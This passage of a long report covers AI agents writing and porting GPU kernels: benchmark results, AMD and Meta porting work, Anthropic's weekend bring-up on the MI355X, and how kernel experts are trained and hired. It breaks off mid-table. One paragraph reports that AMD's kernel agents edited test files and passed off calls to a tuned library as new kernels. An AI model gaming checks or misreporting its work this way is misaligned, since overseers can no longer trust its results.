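In a second round, the agents wrote kernels for larger parts of each model, building on the kernels they had finished for the smaller parts. This raised AKO's end-to-end speedup to 1.25, the highest in the test. Language models gained at most 6%, while YOLOv10, an image-recognition model, ran up to 2.2 times as fast. Only 22 of the 110 sets of winning kernels that the agents produced across both rounds ran correctly without changes.

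*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Atrex-Bench, a benchmark built from records of more than 10,000 accelerators at Alibaba. It covers 30 operations, weighted by the GPU time each uses, and one form of attention accounts for 36% of the weight. The best of six agents, GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the roofline, and Claude Opus 4.7 came next with 5.9%. On a typical operation, neither beat Alibaba's existing kernel, though Claude's kernels ran at 99% of its speed.

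A score of 10.7% is better than it sounds because production kernels are also far from the roofline. Without the weighting, Claude reached about 10% of the roofline on the median operation and nearly matched the deployed kernel, so deployed kernels probably reach only 10 to 15% on such operations. The agents were weakest on operations limited by arithmetic speed, where a kernel must keep the tensor cores busy. Claude's median on these was 0.9% of the roofline, against 20.7% on operations limited by memory bandwidth. GPT-5.5 reached 7.4% on the arithmetic-limited operations, which accounts for most of its higher overall score.

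Two other tests have agents change existing codebases. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 54 tasks based on past improvements to vLLM and SGLang. Each task describes a bottleneck and leaves the agent to fix it. The agents often found the right cause but failed to deliver a working fix. Results also differed substantially between agents running on the same model, so the software around a model matters too. Younesian and colleagues tested AMD's own agent on kernels written in HIP, AMD's C++ dialect. It made single kernels 9 times as fast on average. Kernels inside a complete library became only 1.2 times as fast, though that result comes from four tasks.

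### Why the two groups disagree

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. If a kernel takes a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole system speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Cursor's attention kernel was 1.84 times as fast as the one it replaced, but that kind of attention takes only 2 to 5% of the time a server spends reading a prompt. The expected gain in prompt-reading speed is therefore 0.9 to 2.3%. Lin and colleagues measured 3% in SGLang, so attention's share in their test may have been a little higher, or something else may have changed. In Alibaba's benchmark, one attention operation takes 36% of the GPU time, and the same speedup on that operation would make the whole system about 20% faster.

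This can't explain all of the FastKernels results. Layers take up most of a language model's running time, so if they had become three to six times as fast in use, the models would have sped up by far more than 25%. Some of the measured gain probably came from timing the kernels in isolation.

*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent rewrote a layer from an image-recognition model. The new version was much faster alone but slowed the full model. In the isolated test, the layer had to fetch its input from main memory. In the full model, the previous layer had just produced that input, so it was still in the cache and the original code was already fast. Isolated tests can also miss kernels that read past the end of their data. Such a read may return a harmless number when the neighboring memory is in use, but crash a complete model that arranges memory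 differently.

Kernels also have to work with the software around them. Among the model failures that Oliaro and colleagues could trace to a cause, 86% occurred because a kernel contained code that `torch.compile` could not process or crashed on input shapes that the isolated tests had not tried. Of the layers that had beaten the production version, 37% gave wrong results when they ran on the agent's own lower-level kernels.

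Agents do better when they test their kernels in the complete model. Zeng and colleagues' system starts from a user's program, finds the slowest parts, and accepts a new kernel only if the patched model is still correct and runs faster. With its kernels, Qwen and Llama language models on an H100 ran 1.9 to 3.8 times as fast as they did in ordinary PyTorch. Production servers do not use ordinary PyTorch, however, and against FlashAttention the generated attention kernels were competitive in some settings and slower in others.

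Results also depend on the language and how much help the agents get. Alibaba's team required FlyDSL, AMD's new kernel language, to see whether agents could learn a language they had barely seen in training. Some models called existing PyTorch or vendor code instead. The team then built an agent with a library of 298 reference-kernel files and 244 documents on optimization. In a small trial, its kernels outperformed the hand-tuned production versions of both attention operations. Yang and colleagues concluded that the agents lacked specialized knowledge more than general coding ability.

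### When agents have the experts' designs

*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba, October 2026) tested agents on 26 operations for which experts had written fast kernels. Each agent attempted every task twice, with up to 350 turns per attempt. In one attempt, it also had a written explanation of the expert's design, without the code.

One task is the matrix calculation in Muon, an optimizer. It applies five updates to a matrix X of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers. Each update multiplies X by its transpose to get a smaller square matrix, XXᵀ, calculates a new square matrix P from that, and replaces X with PX. Done directly, the five updates take ten multiplications involving X. But two updates in a row give P₂(P₁X), which equals (P₂P₁)X, so a kernel can combine the square matrices first and apply the result to X once. The expert design does this in two stages and recalculates XXᵀ between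 them to limit rounding error. It needs only four multiplications involving X. It adds multiplications between square matrices, but a multiplication involving X takes 2.7 times as much computation as one of these.

Li and colleagues gave faster kernels higher scores. The first correct kernels that Claude Fable 5 wrote without guidance scored 1, and a failed task counted as 0.5.

| Kernels written by | Score without the expert's design | Score with it |
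|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| Human experts | 2.33 | |

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, wrote kernels that were about 15% faster than the experts' without guidance and 43% faster when it had the experts' designs. Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched the experts when it had their designs, but reached only 59% of their speed without them. Older models therefore still depended heavily on human ideas.

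The comparison somewhat favors the agents. Experts had to write code for each operation that handled all the tested input sizes, and they may have designed it for many others, while the agents could tune for the tested sizes alone. The kernels also ran outside complete models, so the result doesn't show how many would pass tests like those in FastKernels, which run kernels inside complete models. Alibaba's production test used GPT-5.5 and other models that came before GPT-6 Astra, so it is weak evidence of how the newest agents would do.

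The Muon task also shows a problem with speed-of-light scores, which are based on a hardware limit. Kernels from GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ran faster than the limit calculated from the PyTorch code because they did less arithmetic than that code. Some of their scores came out above 1 or negative, and Li and colleagues decided not to report them.

### Frameworks, communication libraries and compilers

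Agents have also written whole layers of the software stack. *VibeTensor* (2026) describes an open-source deep-learning framework from Nvidia that covers everything from the programming interface to GPU memory management. People set the goals, and agents made the changes and checked them with builds, tests and comparisons against other software. Nobody reviewed the individual changes by hand. *VibeTensor* reports a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that are each correct combine into a system that is slower than it should be. Testing the parts in isolation would not reveal this, just as isolated tests missed the faults in many FastKernels winners.

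UW SyFI, a University of Washington group, has had agents build serving software in a project called VibeServe. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (2026) compares the project with the group's contest entry, in which people steered the agent from a Triton version to a CUDA version and then to Nvidia's profiler. VibeServe runs a similar cycle without people steering it, in which one part writes a candidate, another measures it and a third chooses what to try next. The group thinks people's work is moving from writing specialized systems towards defining what counts as correct and fast.

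The evidence is thinner for communication libraries. Oliaro and colleagues had agents write AllReduce and several operations that use it, and ran them in models split across up to four GPUs. They also describe two other benchmarks, both of which time each program alone. In CommBench, agents write communication programs for links inside and between machines. In ParallelKernelBench, they rewrite code that calls NCCL as kernels that communicate while they compute. None of these tests shows that agents could replace all of NCCL, which also has to choose routes across a cluster and handle failed chips.

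Compilers are easier to test than communication libraries when a trusted compiler already exists, because agents can compare the new compiler's results with the trusted one's. Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler in 2026, and C has several mature compilers to compare against. Stapleton's agents had Nvidia's compiler as a reference when they built CUDA++. The agents that extend Nvidia's CAKE compiler have to handle cases that no existing compiler covers, and people still decide which of the agents' changes to merge.

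## Software for chips other than Nvidia's

A company that buys AI chips from several makers can bargain over price and is less exposed when one supplier runs short. For these reasons Meta uses AMD GPUs and accelerators of its own design alongside Nvidia's. The obstacle has been software. A kernel is usually fast on only one family of chips, so each family has needed its own experts.

### Why kernels do not carry over

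AMD's chips cannot run a compiled CUDA kernel, because it is in PTX or SASS, Nvidia's instruction languages. AMD provides tools that translate the kernel's CUDA C++ source code into HIP, AMD's own C++ dialect, and the result usually compiles and gives correct answers. The translated kernel is often slow, because the original programmer chose the tile sizes, thread counts and memory use to fit an Nvidia chip.

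The table compares Nvidia's B200 with two AMD GPUs: the MI355X and its successor, the MI455X, which AMD is putting into racks of 72.

| | Nvidia B200 | AMD MI355X | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads that execute together | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Shared memory per core | 256 KB | 160 KB | 320 KB |
| Special hardware for copying tiles into shared memory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output block of one matrix instruction | 128 rows for near-full speed | 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 | Mostly 16 × 16 |
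| 4-bit formats | NVFP4 and MXFP4 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 and MXFP4 |

A programmer who assumes groups of 32 threads might give each thread one number from a row of 32. On the MI355X, half of each 64-thread group would be idle. The copying hardware matters because Nvidia kernels use it to load four to seven tiles ahead of the arithmetic. In Meta's paper of October 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that loading about two tiles ahead works better on AMD's MI350X, an air-cooled version of the MI355X, since extra tiles only fill its smaller shared memory.

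The order of the tiles matters too. The MI350X has eight chiplets, each with 32 cores and its own cache, whereas all the cores of a B200 share one cache. Suppose the 32 cores on a chiplet each compute one square tile of a matrix product. Each core needs one strip of the first matrix and one of the second, so together they make 64 requests. If the tiles form a 4 × 8 block, the chiplet fetches only 12 strips, 4 from one matrix and 8 from the other, and 81% of the requests find their data already in the cache. If the tiles form a single row of 32, the chiplet has to fetch 33 strips and the share falls to 48%. Triton's default order ignores chiplets, so Meta's engineers renumbered the tiles to keep neighboring tiles on the same chiplet.

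Some common CUDA techniques run slowly on a chip like this. Kernels often have many threads add to one shared counter with atomic operations, which are updates that other threads cannot interrupt. On the MI350X, the chiplets must coordinate each update, and kernels with many threads competing for one counter could run more than ten times slower than on a B200. One Meta kernel checks millions of table indices and counts the invalid ones. The engineers changed it so that the 1,024 threads in a block first add up their counts in pairs, which takes ten steps in shared memory, and then one thread updates the counter. This cut the updates from about a million per batch to about a thousand. With 10% of the indices invalid, the kernel's running time fell from 9.0 milliseconds to 2.1.

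An expert on one AMD chip also has to relearn much for the next. Shan and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, describe the MI455X's instruction set as completely different from the MI355X's, while Nvidia's Rubin stays close to Blackwell. *Scrying the AMD GFX1250 LLVM Tea Leaves* (Nockert, 2026) works out much of the new design from AMD's additions to the open compiler project LLVM, and finds strong similarities to AMD's consumer graphics chips. The MI455X also accepts 4-bit blocks with UE5M3 scales, which researchers had to emulate in software on Blackwell. In July 2026 PyTorch's code for the chip still left out or rejected the most valuable matrix and attention kernels, because nobody had written versions for groups of 32 threads.

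### AMD's software from 2024 to 2026

SemiAnalysis, which uses AMD's chips, has reported on their software three times. In December 2024, after five months of trying to run standard workloads, it concluded that AMD had no chance of catching up with Nvidia. PyTorch's automated tests did not run on any MI300X chips, AMD's main AI chip at the time, so a change to PyTorch could break AMD's version without anyone noticing. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, contacted SemiAnalysis within hours and spent an hour and a half going through its findings the next morning.

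By April 2025 AMD had added the MI300X to those tests, and Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *AMD 2.0*, thought the company had a real chance. They also thought its management was overlooking pay. AMD compared its salaries with those of chip and networking companies such as Juniper, Cisco and Arm, and paid its AI software engineers much less than Nvidia did. Engineers who had turned AMD down told them the work felt like porting features Nvidia had built two years earlier. AMD's developers also had less than a twentieth as many GPUs as Nvidia's. These shortages reinforced each other, because outside researchers wrote for CUDA first. FlashAttention came with CUDA code, and AMD took several quarters to produce its own optimized version.

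The software then improved quickly. On the Kimi K2.5 language model, the MI355X's throughput rose 7.7 times in 25 days, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*. On another model it rose by up to 19 times in three months, and SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* credits the work to two AMD engineers, Todd Chen and Jacky Cheng. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a rise on a third model from 298 to 624 output tokens a second per GPU. The hardware did not change, so these gains are partly due to how slow the early software was. After the 25 days, the MI355X was still about five times slower on Kimi K2.5 than Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, mainly because most AMD setups ran on a single machine of up to eight GPUs.

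By July 2026 Shan and colleagues thought AMD's chances were great if it could fix its production problems and its shortage of test machines. An engineer used to need a couple of machines, but may now run dozens of agents that each need GPUs to test their code. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs for its developers that month and planned 6,000 more GPUs later in the year, which would still leave it with less than a tenth of Nvidia's internal capacity. Managers had also taken machines away from the vLLM team, and vLLM's automated testing got worse.

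Some important work still depends on very few people. The same five or six engineers are responsible for all the planned work on MoRI, AMD's library for spreading a model's experts and cached data across machines. That work covers new communication kernels, fault tolerance and support for the MI455X racks.

### What it took Meta to train on AMD

Meta had run finished models on AMD GPUs since 2024, but training put far more strain on the network and needed many more kernels. The models in the paper recommend content to users, and a single one can multiply matrices of thousands of different shapes. AMD's matrix library used to pick a kernel for each shape from a table of earlier timings, and nobody could time every shape in advance. The team, which had 46 authors from Meta and 12 from AMD, replaced the table with formulas called Origami. For each candidate tile size, Origami estimates

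time per tile = first load + steps × max(arithmetic time, memory time) + final store

and multiplies it by the number of rounds the cores need to get through all the tiles. It picks the fastest option in microseconds, and its choices reach 93% of the speed that exhaustive testing finds.

AMD's communication library, RCCL, also needed repairs. It was at first half as fast as Nvidia's counterpart, NCCL. One cause was a message format with 128-byte writes, which AMD's hardware splits in two because its cache lines hold 64 bytes. The engineers switched to 64-byte packets with 56 bytes of data and 8 of signals, which doubled the speed of AllGather and ReduceScatter. Together with other changes, this brought RCCL to within 10 to 15% of NCCL's speed.

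They also tuned the Triton kernels by hand. Four changes cut the forward pass of one attention kernel from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds. One of the four, a smaller matrix instruction, slowed the backward pass, so they used it only in the forward pass. Finally, they changed the models. An MI350X has 288 GB of memory, compared with the B200's 180 GB, so Meta could use larger batches and recompute fewer intermediate results, which sped up training by 20%.

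After this work, training ran up to 1.5 times as fast as the directly translated version. Across a set of production models, AMD's MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's throughput, and Meta now trains on tens of thousands of MI350Xs. The comparison used the GPUs as Meta installs them, with the MI350X limited to 1,000 watts and the B200 to 750 so that air can cool it. The MI350X therefore did about three-quarters as much work per watt of its power limit as the B200. Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has not yet published a detailed analysis of their speed.

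Agents compiled the translated code, read the error messages and fixed the code until it built. They also wrote substitutes for CUDA libraries that AMD lacked. To tune the kernels, the engineers first worked out from a few important ones why AMD's chip was slow and wrote down the remedies as instructions. Agents then applied those instructions to the many less important kernels, typically making them 1.6 to 2 times as fast as before.

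### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google's TPUs have the largest group of outside programmers after the GPU makers' chips, largely because Google lends them out for free. Its TPU Research Cloud gives researchers temporary use of small groups of chips, and sometimes more than 1,000 for a week or two. Patel and colleagues mention a high-school student who used it in 2020 to train a rival to GPT-2, and the open model GPT-J, whose published code taught others how to use TPUs. AMD copied the idea with its own developer cloud. Most outside TPU programmers write JAX, though, and leave the machine code to the XLA compiler, which Google's engineers maintain. Google has hired for that work more easily than AMD, because engineers who wanted to compete with Nvidia often chose Google's TPU team for the pay and the better chance of success.

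Companies can also buy TPUs in bulk. Anthropic (2026) called its agreement with Google and Broadcom its largest commitment to computing power so far. The agreement gives Anthropic strong reasons to employ TPU experts, but the company needed Google's help with the XLA fault that dropped likely tokens from Claude's answers.

Fewer outsiders have worked on Amazon's Trainium. The most prominent is Anthropic, which runs Claude on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. Some of Amazon's code is public, and Nvidia accepted parts of it into its data-transfer library, NIXL, before it accepted code from AMD.

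Least is known about who can program Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek's engineers ran their MegaMoE kernel on them and measured large speedups, so at least one company besides Huawei can write fast kernels for Ascend. Export controls on Nvidia's chips give other Chinese companies a reason to learn, but nobody has published how many have.

### Claude's weekend on the MI355X

Anthropic's move to AMD's chips went much faster. At AMD's conference in July 2026, Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, said the company had expected getting its models to run on the MI355X to be a big project. Instead, one engineer left Claude working on an AMD rack over the weekend. On Monday the engineer had a chart showing that a leading Anthropic model's speed on the hardware had kept rising while no human was working on it. This account comes from 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.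 In Shan and colleagues' slightly different account, Brown ran Claude himself.

Brown's story gives no final speed. In November, ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic gave more detail in slides for investors, which 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) describes. According to the slides, Claude Mythos Preview got prompt processing for one internal model running at a usable speed on the MI355X in about three days, compared with 6 to 12 months by earlier methods. Claude ported or wrote nearly all the kernels, with little human help. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) also reports three days, and the same upper limit of 12 months for earlier methods.

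A note on the slides restricts the figure to prompt processing for that one model, so it does not cover training, the rest of inference or every performance optimization. In prompt processing, a model reads its input before generating an answer. All the input tokens are available at once, so a kernel can multiply large matrices. Generation is slow because it produces one token at a time, and it also has to manage cached data for many users whose answers have different lengths. The bring-up therefore covered only part of what a company needs to serve a model, and it is unclear from the word "usable" how close the kernels came to the MI355X's roofline.

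The 6 to 12 months is Anthropic's estimate of how long the old way of working took, so the contrast depends on what that work included. Modular's compiler was designed to support several makers' chips, and in 2025 the company tuned its software for the MI355X in two weeks (Modular, 2025). A company with portable software could already work far faster than Anthropic's baseline, though Modular had spent years building that software.

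AMD and Anthropic both gain from this story. Constantin (2026), in *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*, reports that AMD will invest up to that amount and that Claude will speed up the development of AMD's ROCm platform. Anthropic plans to deploy up to two gigawatts of AMD hardware, which AMD says will be MI455Xs, starting in the first half of 2027. Most of the kernels Claude wrote for the MI355X will therefore need replacing, and Anthropic will soon have to repeat the work on a chip with few public kernels to learn from.

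### How much of the staffing barrier is left

Agents have made it much easier to produce a first working port. Anthropic needed one engineer for a job that usually takes dozens. SemiAnalysis has two and a half engineers working on its benchmarks. They use agents to fix faults in the serving software for new models on AMD's chips, which they say would have been impossible a few months earlier. In both cases the agents had a working version on another chip to copy and check their work against, which makes porting easier than writing new software.

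Getting from a working port to a dependable one still takes specialists. AMD has built agents for this work too. In an interview, *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents* (Bronsdon, 2026), Anush Elangovan, who leads AMD's AI software, explained how the agents profile workloads and keep searching for faster kernels. One agent rewrote a matrix kernel on the MI355X and made the whole serving system about 22% faster. Gains on another type of kernel stalled at about 10%. AMD's engineers also had to stop the agents from editing the test files or calling a tuned library and presenting it as a new kernel. An early version of the system mistakenly timed the original kernel instead of the agent's.

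Problems that appear only when several optimizations run together are harder to hand over. Until March 2026, a DeepSeek model on AMD chips scored above 95% on school math problems in one setup but near zero when engineers added another optimization that divides up the attention work. AMD has fixed this, but Shan and colleagues say that such combinations still work only for some models and network layouts. MoRI's five or six engineers are responsible for this area.

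So agents make it cheaper for a company to try a second or third kind of chip, and they probably matter most to companies that could never have hired a full porting team. For AMD itself, the shortage has partly moved from people to test machines.

How well people understand each port depends on how the work is done. Meta's engineers found the causes of the slowness themselves, published them and contributed the fixes to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm. Other engineers can learn from that record, even if no one has read every kernel the agents tuned. But Meta also says it is an advantage that its researchers no longer need to master the hardware, so fewer of them will have a reason to learn it. At Anthropic, Claude wrote nearly all the kernels over a few days, and that speed does not show that an engineer could now explain or repair them.

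That could matter for Anthropic in particular, since its missing-token bug occurred only on TPUs and was hard to trace even there. An engineer facing a similar bug on the MI355X could read AMD's open compiler, but would start from kernels that no colleague had written.

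## How people learn this work, and what AI does to those routes

For most of the history of GPU computing, a researcher who needed a kernel that no library provided had to write it. Many of the best-known experts learned the work this way, and university courses came later. AI agents can now write the kernel, which removes one practical reason to learn how.

### Graphics, supercomputers and research

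In 2000 Ian Buck was in a small computer graphics group at Stanford that was trying to run general calculations on gaming GPUs. The chips accepted only graphics commands. According to The Next Platform, the group got a GPU to multiply matrices by telling it to draw a triangle. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Ian Buck Talks GPGPU*, Buck recalled that moving an application to a GPU took a PhD in computer graphics as well as knowledge of the application. The group had trouble finding people who understood both graphics and a field such as molecular dynamics.

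*Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) presented a language that extended C and hid much of the graphics hardware. Programmers wrote operations on streams, which are collections of data elements that need similar work. Brook restricted how a program could use memory because the graphics chips of the time did. Buck dropped that restriction in CUDA, which he started at Nvidia in 2005 with one other engineer. CUDA gave programmers a large pool of threads that could use memory in any pattern. Nvidia announced CUDA on 8 November 2006, according to GfxSpeak's *ATI, NVIDIA Reach for High Performance Computing Status*, and released it to developers in 2007.

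CUDA made GPU programming accessible to scientists who already knew C or Fortran. Oil and gas companies, defense users and research laboratories were among the first to adopt it. In 2012, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built Titan, then the world's most powerful supercomputer for science, with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Many of these scientists were expert at writing equations in Fortran but had less experience splitting work among threads. Nvidia therefore also backed OpenACC, in which the programmer marks the parts of a program that could run in parallel and the compiler generates the parallel code. In 2015, Buck said that more than 8,000 scientists used OpenACC, but conceded that CUDA still gave the best results.

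AI researchers learned to write kernels because they needed speed. Alex Krizhevsky was a graduate student at the University of Toronto when he wrote the CUDA code for his 2012 image-recognition network. Tri Dao was a doctoral student at Stanford when he and his colleagues wrote FlashAttention. A student in either position today could have an agent write a working kernel within hours, but would learn much less about the chip.

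### Courses, textbooks and communities

University courses now teach much of what Buck's generation worked out alone. Georgia Tech (2026) links its fall GPU course to *Programming Massively Parallel Processors*, a widely used textbook. The course's topics include bank conflicts, where threads wait because their data are in the same section of shared memory, and occupancy, the share of a core's warp slots that a kernel fills. The course ends with microarchitecture and assembly. Students in a separate online course, Georgia Tech's *GPU HW/SW* (2026), read research papers on hardware and learn "basic CUDA programming skills".

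Stanford has two of the best-known courses. In CS149, *Parallel Computing* (2025), students wrote a CUDA program that draws circles, then a kernel for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Their last assignment was "Make the World's Fastest CUDA Kernels". In CS336, students build a language model from scratch. For the spring 2026 systems assignment, they wrote FlashAttention-2 in Triton, then a version of their training code that runs across several GPUs. Stanford warns CS336 students to expect to write at least ten times as much code as in other classes.

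Courses like Stanford's CS336 are expensive to run. Stanford selects the students by application and caps their number because of the computing they need. Anyone can follow the recorded lectures, but in March 2026 a person studying alone had to pay about $5 to $7.50 an hour to rent a B200 GPU. Google's book on scaling and Hugging Face's playbooks teach the distributed side of the work to people outside universities, though readers still need a cluster to practice on.

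GPU MODE, a community that began as a reading group, lets members test kernels without buying hardware. They submit kernels to a bot on the chat service Discord, which runs them on the community's machines and ranks them by speed (GPU MODE, *Getting Started*). Participation is easier to measure here than in the courses. GPU MODE's *News and Announcements* (2025) reports that a two-month contest with AMD drew over 30,000 submissions from at least 163 teams. The best entries were faster than AMD's own kernels, and several top competitors published their techniques.

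A CS336 graduate has written and profiled a fast attention kernel, but the kernel follows a 2023 design and is written in Triton, which hides much of the chip. A CS149 graduate has managed threads directly and has also programmed a second manufacturer's chip. Neither course's assignments include tracing a compiler fault through SASS, and no course can easily reproduce a hang on 10,000 GPUs. People learn to fix such problems at the companies that own the clusters.

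### Homework that an agent can do

Instructors have responded to agents mostly with rules. CS336 students may ask a chatbot about concepts or low-level programming but may not have it solve an assignment. The instructors also urge students to turn off AI autocomplete, which they found made it much harder to engage deeply with the material. Stanford (2026) gives agents written instructions to act as teaching assistants and leave the solutions to the students. The *Syllabus* for a university course on accelerators gives 85% of the grade to lab work and bars students from using language models to write the final version.

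Contests reward the fastest kernel however it was produced, so now that AI can write competitive kernels, a high rank is no longer good evidence that a person can write them. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), a model wrote Triton kernels for an earlier GPU MODE contest that were over 15% faster than the best human entries on all four types of GPU. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that in a linear-algebra contest GPU MODE held in summer 2026, one participant used a coding agent to make more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks and came 12th of 183. *Three trends from MLSys 2026* (Dunn-OConnor, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports that Mark Saroufim, who helps run GPU MODE, showed a conference in May that novices with agents could place near the top.

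GPU MODE also collects the entries as training data for AI. Its 2025 contest with AMD produced more kernels than KernelBook, which researchers gathered by searching all of GitHub. People who entered to learn may therefore have helped train the models that later entrants used.

### The MLSys contest of 2026

The MLSys conference held a contest in 2026 that shows what people still contribute when agents write the code. Teams of up to five wrote kernels for the B200, either by hand or with agents, according to MLSys' *FlashInfer AI Kernel Generation Contest* (2026). The three tracks were mixture-of-experts layers, DeepSeek's sparse attention, and gated delta networks, an alternative to attention that takes less compute. *AI-Assisted Gated DeltaNet Optimization on NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) describes two categories of entry. Full-Agent teams submitted an agent that had to reproduce the kernel from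 start to finish, while Agent-Assisted teams worked with agents and submitted the finished code.

UW SyFI, the University of Washington group, placed first in the Full-Agent category for gated delta networks and second in the Agent-Assisted one, in a contest with 245 submissions. No member wrote or edited kernel code. The organizers judged the categories separately, so the placings don't show that the group's unsupervised agent wrote the faster kernel. In the assisted entry, people mostly gave one-sentence directions such as "try warp specialization" or "look at the bank-conflict counter".

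A team from the Chinese company Baidu compared the two ways of working directly. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, measured both sets of kernels against those in FlashInfer, the public library that gave the contest its name:

| Operation | Speed with people steering | Speed with agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.7× | 14.5× |
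| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 18.1× | 3.8× |
| Gated delta network, reading a prompt | 13.7× | 1.03× |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62× | 0.27× |
| Gated delta network, generating text | 1.12× | 0.83× |

The steered kernels were faster every time, by factors of 1.35 to 13.25. People wrote the agents' instructions and testing system, collected reference code from libraries such as DeepGEMM, and decided which kernels to keep. When progress stopped, they switched to a different AI model or programming language. However, the unsupervised agents ran on different search software, which may explain part of the gap.

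A third team came from Intellifusion, a company in Shenzhen. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* that their agents used about 1.9 billion tokens on three kernels, and that people neither edited nor reviewed the code. Their mixture-of-experts kernel was 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's in the official evaluation, compared with a best score of 1.68 in the assisted category. However, prize rules related to US export controls kept the team off the list of prizewinners.

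Luo and colleagues had to step in for three recurring reasons. The agents kept making small changes after such changes had stopped helping. They sometimes threw out a good change because an unrelated bug appeared at the same time, and they overlooked useful published examples. The researchers concluded that redirecting agents often takes only limited knowledge of the field, not deep CUDA expertise.

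That conclusion is plausible for contests, but the agents had considerable expert knowledge to draw on. Luo and colleagues gave them notes on Blackwell's instructions, and the agents found DeepGEMM and FlashInfer through web searches. UW SyFI's directions were short, but a person has to know what a bank conflict is to suggest looking for one. According to the abstract of the MLSys talk *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code*, very few AI-written kernels are reliable enough for production without significant human supervision. None of these teams tested whether people who had only steered agents could provide that supervision.

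### Anthropic's hiring test

Companies have had the same difficulty when hiring. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance team, described how successive Claude models had made the company's hiring test useless.

Hume wrote the first version of the test in two weeks, after Anthropic was short of performance engineers for its growing clusters. Candidates received a slow program and a simulator of an imaginary accelerator similar to a TPU. They could use AI and had four hours to make the program faster, for example by spreading the work across cores or packing several instructions into each clock cycle. The program searched through trees of yes-or-no decisions and was unrelated to deep learning, because Hume thought people with good fundamentals could learn the specifics on the job.

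About 1,000 people took the test over a year and a half, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. An early candidate who scored far above the rest soon worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and the test let them show a skill that wasn't evident from their résumés.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude Code. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume wrote a second version that started where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. That version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it had wrongly concluded that memory bandwidth ruled out further gains. Most people stop there too. When Hume told it what speed was possible,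 it found the trick it had missed, and after two hours it matched the best human result. The person who set that result had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

Some colleagues proposed banning AI. Hume refused, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI on the job. Another proposal was to pass only people who clearly beat what Claude could do alone. But candidates typically spent half of the two hours reading the problem, so anyone trying to steer Claude would always be behind it.

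Hume next tried a problem from real work, rearranging data on a TPU without bank conflicts. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think, probably because many engineers had written about the same difficulty. The version of the test that finally worked consists of puzzles in a tiny, strange instruction set, modeled on a series of programming games. Hume regretted that the test no longer resembles the job.

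When people had unlimited time on the original test, their fastest solution was still well ahead of Claude's best, even after Claude had many hours of computing. But that comparison only went up to Opus 4.5, and GPT-6 Astra has since beaten human experts on Alibaba's kernel tests.

Hume says Anthropic still needs more strong engineers. Its engineers now spend their time on hard debugging, system design, performance analysis, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Beginners used to prepare for this work by optimizing kernels, as the early high scorer did after joining. If Claude takes over most kernel optimization, new hires will have to learn debugging and checking some other way.

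### What employers advertise for

At least some employers want experience with agents on top of the older skills. In summer 2026, Nvidia advertised for a *Senior Inference Engineer, GPU Kernel Optimization* to join a team that builds agents to improve kernels at the assembly level. Applicants must have built or directed such agents, know how to profile a GPU, have a working knowledge of CUDA, CUTLASS or Triton, and be able to read PTX or SASS. Nvidia also wants six or more years of experience.

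Makora's March advertisement also asked for expert kernel writers. These two advertisements suggest that people who direct agents still need to understand what the agents produce. Two advertisements are too few to establish how common the requirement is, and they offer little evidence about beginners, since both employers wanted people who already had the skill. The number of first jobs in kernel work would be more informative, but no employer publishes it.

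### A model of the supply

The number of beginners matters because a group of experts can shrink for years without anyone being dismissed. Suppose a fixed share of experts leaves each year and a fixed number of newcomers arrives:

experts next year = experts this year × (1 − share who leave) + newcomers

The pool settles where arrivals equal departures, so:

long-run pool = newcomers / share who leave

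With 1,000 experts, 8% leaving and 80 arriving, the pool is stable, because 8% of 1,000 is 80. If only 16 arrive, the pool loses 64 people in the first year and eventually settles at 16 / 0.08 = 200. After *t* years it contains

200 + 800 × 0.92^t

people, which is about 550 after ten years. All these inputs are assumptions, because nobody has measured them. The starting figure is close to the low end of the earlier estimate of the whole workforce, and an 8% loss implies an average career of about 12 years. The table shows how much the result depends on them, with figures rounded to the nearest ten.

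| Newcomers a year | Share who leave | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
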